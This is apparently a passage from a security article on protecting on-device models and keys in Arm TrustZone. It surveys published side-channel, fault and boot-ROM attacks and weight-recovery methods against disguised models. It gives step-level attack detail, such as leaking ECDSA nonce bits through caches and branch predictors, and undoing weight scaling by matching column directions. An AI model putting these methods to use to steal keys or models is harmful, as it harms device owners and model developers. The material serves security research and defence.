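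The pair showed that KeyMaster left traces in the cache that an attacker could measure, even though some Arm processors have a feature called AutoLock that makes such attacks harder. In follow-up work on a Galaxy S6, they tested the AES code separately from KeyMaster and recovered a full 256-bit key with seven minutes of measurements and less than a minute of analysis on a laptop's graphics chip. GCM, the more complicated AES mode that KeyMaster uses, took 40 minutes of measurements and 30 minutes of analysis.

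This answers only part of the objection. The code and the phone were real, but the researchers recovered the keys from the AES code in isolation and did not extract KeyMaster's own key from the secure world. In *Trust Dies in Darkness*, Shakevsky, Ronen and Wool later reported other flaws in Samsung's key store, this time in its cryptographic design, on flagship phones from the Galaxy S8 to the S21.

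### A signing key from Qualcomm's key store

Ryan, a consultant at the security company NCC Group, extracted a 256-bit private key from a working key store on a Nexus 5X with firmware from March 2017. The key was for ECDSA, a widely used signature method. Apps can use such a key to prove to a server that a request comes from a particular phone.

For each signature, ECDSA picks a fresh secret number *k*, called a nonce. With the private key *x*, the message's fingerprint *m* and a public number *q*, it computes a value *r* from *k* and then

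*s* = *k*^−1 × (*m* + *r* × *x*) mod *q*

The signature consists of *r* and *s*. Anyone who learns *k* for one signature can solve this equation for *x*. Part of *k* is enough if the attacker has several signatures. With four bits of each nonce from about 80 signatures, an attacker can reliably find a 256-bit key using known mathematical methods.

Qualcomm's programmers had tried to prevent this. Their code used bits of *k* to choose one of eight table entries, and a simple lookup would have revealed the choice through the cache. The code therefore read all eight entries in order, starting from a random one, and used eight masks to discard all but the one it needed.

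But the code that set up the masks took a slightly different path for the mask that kept its entry. Ryan detected this path through the branch target buffer, the table of recent jumps that both worlds share, and the starting entry through the data cache. For example, if the code started at entry 7 and kept the fifth entry it read, it had read entries 7, 8, 1, 2 and 3, so it kept entry 3. The chosen entry revealed the top three bits of *k*, and a similar flaw at the end of the calculation revealed the last bit.

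The attack needed many measurements during each signature, so Ryan used a second core to interrupt the secure world repeatedly. At each interrupt, the processor returned to Android, where the attack code examined the caches before the secure world continued. Ryan read the processor's counters of cache misses and wrong branch predictions, which any kernel can use and which are much less noisy than timing. An attacker could interrupt a trusted app in the same way while it decrypts a long model file.

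The interrupts slowed each signature to about four seconds. Ryan collected 12,000 signatures in 14 hours and discarded any that were unclear, which left 102, two of them wrong. He ran the final calculation on random groups of 84, hoping for a group without errors, and found the key on the fifth try, after about two minutes.

Ryan had tailored the attack to one phone and one firmware version. It would not work on the Pixel XL firmware that Ryan also examined, because that firmware used the same algorithm but set its masks without branches. However, Qualcomm listed 35 chipsets affected by the flaw, and Vulners' entry for it, *CVE-2018-11976*, includes the Snapdragon 820, 835 and 845, which powered many flagship phones.

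Ryan reported the flaw in March 2018. Qualcomm had distributed a fix by October and then notified phone makers and carriers, who needed another six months to recertify their software. Ryan published in April 2019.

Software can close this leak by avoiding any branch that depends on a secret. Newer Nexus 5X firmware also cleared the branch target buffer when switching worlds, probably in response to the Spectre attacks on processors, but it did not clear the data or instruction caches. Blocking the interrupts would be difficult because Android needs prompt interrupts to run well. App developers can slow an attacker by limiting how often a key may be used or requiring a fingerprint for each use.

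A more thorough solution is to keep keys off the main processor. Android 9 added support for StrongBox, a key store that runs on a separate security chip and shares no caches with Android. Google's Pixel 2, released in 2017, already contained such a chip.

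## 2020 to 2026: neural networks inside TrustZone and what the attacks expose

A separate security chip can protect a key, but it is far too small to run a neural network. Designs that protect a whole model therefore rely on TrustZone on the main processor. Some run the entire model in the secure world. Others use partitioned inference, which runs a small part of the model in the secure world and the rest, often disguised, on an untrusted processor such as the phone's graphics chip.

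### The whole model in the secure world

TZ-LLM, the language model design described above, keeps everything in the secure world. The largest model Wang and colleagues tested, Llama-3-8B, has eight billion weights. At 8 bits per weight, the model and its working data take up 8.4 gigabytes, and phones have at most 24 gigabytes of memory in total. TZ-LLM therefore borrows the memory from Android for each request.

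A straightforward implementation of a language model in the secure world is too slow to use. On the test board, preparation took 11.6 seconds: 2.3 to start the software, up to 4.2 to clear a continuous stretch of memory, 0.9 to decrypt the weights, and most of the rest to read the file. The processor then spent 164 seconds working through a prompt of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it could start answering. The board's neural accelerator does that step 12.5 times as fast, but the secure world normally has no driver for it.

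TZ-LLM adds only about 1,000 lines of code to the secure world to start accelerator jobs and collect the results. Android's driver does everything else, and the hardware blocks that driver from using the accelerator while a secure job runs. Copying the driver into the secure world would add more than 60,000 lines, any of which could contain a flaw.

TZ-LLM cut the wait for the first word by 76% to 91% by using the accelerator and overlapping the preparation steps. The wait was still 5% to 28% longer than with an unprotected model loaded from flash, and the rest of the answer came 1.3% to 4.9% more slowly. An unprotected model already in memory answered short prompts several times sooner than TZ-LLM. These figures come from an Orange Pi board with 16 gigabytes of memory, so results on a phone may differ.

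Wang and colleagues trust the hardware, the secure monitor, the trusted OS and the trusted app that runs the model, but no other trusted app. Their threat model excludes side channels and physical attacks on the memory chips, whose contents TrustZone does not encrypt.

### Splitting the model

Partitioned inference began as a way to work around TrustZone's small memory and lack of an accelerator. DarkneTZ (2020) ran a network's last layers in the secure world, because those reveal the most about the training data, and left the other layers unprotected. An attacker can therefore copy most of the model without breaking into TrustZone.

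ShadowNet (2023) instead disguises the weights of the exposed layers. Most of a network's computation is matrix multiplication, and multiplying the weights by a secret number multiplies the result by the same number. ShadowNet scales and shuffles the weights before giving them to the accelerator. The secure world then reverses these changes in the results and computes the simpler steps between layers. Data has to cross between the worlds at every layer, which slows the model down.

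*Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reduced this to two crossings per request. The secure world disguises the whole model in advance by multiplying each weight matrix by random matrices on both sides. For each request, the secure world disguises the input, the accelerator runs the whole disguised model, and the secure world recovers the answer. Amulet took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as an unprotected model, but was eight to nine times as fast as running everything in the TEE without an accelerator. TZ-LLM's overhead looks much lower, although the two teams used different models and baselines.

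Mao and colleagues assume an attacker who controls everything outside the TEE and can query the model any number of times. They also assume that the TEE is perfectly secure, so the attacker sees only its inputs and outputs. They don't try to prevent someone from training an imitation on those outputs, which can also be done to a model on a company's server.

### What an attacker would get

The table shows how the attacks on TrustZone, and one on the disguise itself, would affect both kinds of design. The entries for the older attacks are inferences from how the designs work, since nobody appears to have tried those attacks on these designs.

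| Attack | Whole model in the secure world | Disguised model outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Control of the trusted OS | Plain weights and the model key | The secrets that undo the disguise |
| Stolen model key | The whole model file | The same, if the phone keeps the encrypted original |
| Self-signed trusted app | Nothing without a further weakness | Nothing without a further weakness |
| Cache timing or repeated interrupts | Mostly the structure | Little, since the structure is usually visible |
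| Faults through clock or voltage | Unknown | Unknown; the attacker already controls the accelerator |
| Analysis of the disguised weights | Does not apply | The weights, if the disguise is weak |

An attacker who controls the trusted OS, as Beniamini did in 2016, defeats TZ-LLM completely. They could read the weights after the trusted app decrypts them, or take the model key.

A self-signed app like the one CLKSCREW loaded achieves less, because the attacker would need another flaw to cross the barrier between trusted apps. The attacker might also succeed if the trusted OS identified the model's app only by an ID that a self-signed app could copy.

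Wang and colleagues knew of no public report of anyone stealing a language model's weights from a device through a side channel. This is weak evidence that such models are safe, because app makers have barely adopted these designs, so attackers have had few targets.

### Boot flaws in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still find flaws that would give an attacker this kind of control. Donjon, the research team at cryptocurrency wallet maker Ledger, found two in phones with processors from MediaTek, one of the largest suppliers of phone chips.

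One flaw lies in the software that starts the phone. According to The Block's *Ledger researchers expose Android flaw enabling wallet seed theft in seconds* (2026), an attacker who has the phone can extract the keys that protect its encrypted storage before Android loads. Ledger's researchers recovered the PIN and the secrets of several cryptocurrency wallets in under a minute. They estimated that the flaw could affect a quarter of Android phones, including models that use Trustonic's trusted OS. The technology site Beebom identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-20435 and reports that the researchers tested it on a CMF Phone 1. MediaTek has sent phone makers a fix, but each phone remains vulnerable until its maker delivers the update.

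The other flaw is in the read-only start-up code of MediaTek's Dimensity 7300 chip, so no update can fix it. Particle.news' *Ledger Discloses Unpatchable Boot-ROM Flaw in MediaTek Dimensity 7300* reports that the team used electromagnetic pulses to gain the processor's highest privilege level, where the secure monitor runs. Each attempt took about a second and had a 0.1% to 1% chance of success, so an attacker would need roughly two to 17 minutes on average. MediaTek, which learned of the flaw in May 2025, replied that the chip was never meant to withstand such attacks.

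Both attacks require physical access to the phone, which reduces the danger to ordinary owners but does not hinder a model thief. Ledger's team did not attack a neural network, but TZ-LLM has no defence against an attacker with the secure monitor's privileges, and a model key would plausibly be as exposed as the storage keys were.

### What the cache reveals about a network

The cache attack on AES worked because the key determined which table entries the program read. Matrix multiplication, by contrast, reads every weight in a fixed order whatever the values are, so the access pattern reveals the size of the matrices but not their contents.

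*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) showed that the sizes of the matrices reveal information about a neural network. Software libraries split large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The attacker knows the block size, so they can work out the dimensions of each matrix by counting the blocks with Prime+Probe or a related method.

These dimensions reveal the design of each layer. Image-recognition networks, for example, slide small square filters over a picture with several channels, such as red, green and blue. The library arranges the data in a matrix with as many rows as the number of channels times the area of the filter. If a layer has 64 input channels and the attacker measures 576 rows, the filter's area is 576 / 64 = 9, so the filter is 3 by 3.

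For VGG, a well-known image-recognition network, Yan and colleagues narrowed more than 10^35 possible structures to 16. The attacker still has to find the weights, but many methods for finding them start from a known structure.

In *DNN Latency Sequencing* (2026), Park, Kong and colleagues recovered the structures of neural networks running in SGX, Intel's TEE, without using the cache. They interrupted the processor after nearly every instruction and timed each one. Different kinds of layer call different functions, and each function has a characteristic sequence of timings. The attacker needs to know which software library runs the network. Across three common libraries, the recovered structures were 93.6% to 97.3% accurate.

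Neither team attacked a phone, and Yan and colleagues targeted code for server processors outside any TEE. But Park and colleagues note that other researchers have reproduced the interrupt technique on TrustZone, and Ryan had already used repeated interrupts to steal a signing key from a Nexus 5X.

An attacker may not need either method against TZ-LLM. The system exposes to Android how much secure memory the model requests for each set of weights and how long each accelerator job runs. Wang and colleagues accept that this may reveal the model's structure, and suggest loading dummy weights and running dummy jobs as a defence. If a company has adapted a public model such as Llama, the structure is already known.

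### When the weights leak too

Some parts of a network do behave differently depending on the weights. After each layer, a network applies an activation function, a formula that transforms each result. The code for some of these functions takes different paths for different numbers. An attacker who chooses the inputs can look for the point where the path changes, which depends on the weights.

In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman (2025) used such differences to recover all the first-layer weights of a small network inside SGX, with an average error below 1%. The attack tracked which memory pages the network accessed at each instruction and took 20 queries per input for each weight. Weeks earlier, Moon and colleagues had written that nobody had yet extracted weights using interrupts.

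The network had just 11 inputs, and the attack recovered some of the weights in deeper layers only under certain conditions. The attack would also be hard to apply directly to a language model, whose users supply words rather than numbers of their choice. In their survey *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025) add that how much the weights leak varies with the layer and the input.

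Decision trees are much more exposed than neural networks. A tree reaches its answer through a series of comparisons, such as whether an applicant's income is below 40,000, and each result determines which comparison comes next. An attacker can find the threshold by varying the income and watching which path the tree takes. The path reveals the learned model itself, whereas a neural network's execution path mostly reveals its structure. In *TrEEStealer*, Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) used this kind of leak to extract close copies of decision trees from TEEs with fewer queries than earlier attacks.

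The short model key remains a better target than the weights of a neural network in TrustZone. TZ-LLM decrypts its weights with the OpenSSL library, which can avoid the lookup tables that leaked the key in TruSpy.

### Faults in the accelerator

TZ-LLM lets Android's driver control the accelerator's frequency, so an attacker might be able to overclock the accelerator as CLKSCREW overclocked a processor core. Nobody has demonstrated this. The accelerator would have to accept unsafe settings, and the attacker would have to work out the weights from wrong answers, because a faulty multiplication would not reveal them directly.

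CLKSCREW's attack on AES would not apply directly to TZ-LLM's model decryption either. TZ-LLM never exposes its decrypted blocks to Android, so the attacker could not compare correct and faulty results.

Moon and colleagues suggest that an attacker who controls the clock could also slow the accelerator down to make existing side channels easier to measure, but they did not test this.

### Breaking the disguise

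Partitioned inference can fail even if TrustZone works perfectly, because the attacker already has the disguised weights and can analyse them, as two recent attacks did.

The first attack relies on the fact that most companies adjust a public language model instead of training their own from scratch. The adjustment changes the model's weights only slightly. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues treated each column of a weight matrix as an arrow with a length and a direction. ShadowNet and most similar designs shuffle the arrows and change their lengths, but leave their directions fully or almost fully recoverable.

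Suppose a public model contains the column (3, 4), and the company's training changes it to (3.1, 4.0). The secure world multiplies the new column by a secret 7, which gives (21.7, 28), and moves it to another position. The attacker compares directions and finds that (3, 4) is the closest match among the public columns. They shrink the disguised column to the public one's length of 5 and get about (3.06, 3.95). A little training on the model's answers corrects the remaining error.

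The team tested five disguises on models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are small by current standards, and recovered the weights with over 98% accuracy. By their measure, the stolen copies performed 1.67 times as well as imitations trained only on the model's answers. The figure for unprotected models was 1.70, so the disguises gave almost no protection. The attack needs a related public model, so it would not work on a model trained from scratch. The researchers also proposed a disguise that changes each column's direction by mixing in a secret combination of columns.

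The attack in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) needed no public model. It targets designs in which the secure world adds random noise to the data before sending it to the accelerator. The secure world must then subtract the effect of the noise, but calculating that effect would take the same large multiplication it was trying to avoid. These designs instead prepare a small set of noise patterns and their effects in advance, then mix them in new random proportions for each request.

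The mixtures aren't random enough to hide all of the data. With two stored patterns in three-dimensional space, for example, every mixture lies on the same plane, so no noise hides the data in the direction perpendicular to it. The attacker collects many messages to work out where the noise can lie, then uses the unprotected part of the data to recover the secret order in which the secure world shuffled the weights.

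Saini and colleagues recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes. At that rate, all 32 layers would take a little over three hours. They also showed that the attack scales to models with 405 billion weights. Creating fresh noise each time would prevent the attack but remove most of partitioned inference's speed advantage.

Neither attack targeted Amulet, which uses random matrices to change the directions of the weights. Mao and colleagues also offer a mathematical proof that the disguised model reveals nothing about the original, but the proof does not cover the secure world that creates the disguise.

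### Virtualization as an alternative

ASGARD, designed by Moon and colleagues, runs the model in a protected virtual machine, a separate software environment with its own small operating system. This avoids both the disguise and TrustZone's cramped secure world. A hypervisor, a program with more privileges than the Android kernel, keeps Android out of the virtual machine's memory. ASGARD builds on one that Google developed for Android.

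The virtual machine runs Linux, so it can use the accelerator maker's existing driver. The hypervisor gives it sole control of the accelerator while it works. The virtual machine starts only if the phone is locked to its maker's software and the model's owner has signed the virtual machine's contents. On first use, the virtual machine proves its identity to the model owner's server, which then sends the model over an encrypted connection.

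ASGARD ran six small image and text networks between 1.4% faster and 6.1% slower than they ran unprotected. It was sometimes faster because the researchers had also reorganised the work to reduce interruptions. In a separate comparison, it was 4.3 times as fast as ShadowNet. Moon and colleagues did not test a model close to the size of Llama-3-8B.

The model no longer runs in the secure world, but a flaw in the trusted OS would still expose it, as in TZ-LLM, because the hypervisor cannot block secure-world software from accessing it. Moon and colleagues also exclude side channels and physical attacks from their threat model, and they let Android control the accelerator's clock.

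Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture, a planned extension to its processors, would remove much of this dependence. It provides protected virtual machines that the secure world cannot read and encrypts their memory. Moon and colleagues expect that ASGARD could run on it, but Wang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no mobile device yet had such hardware.
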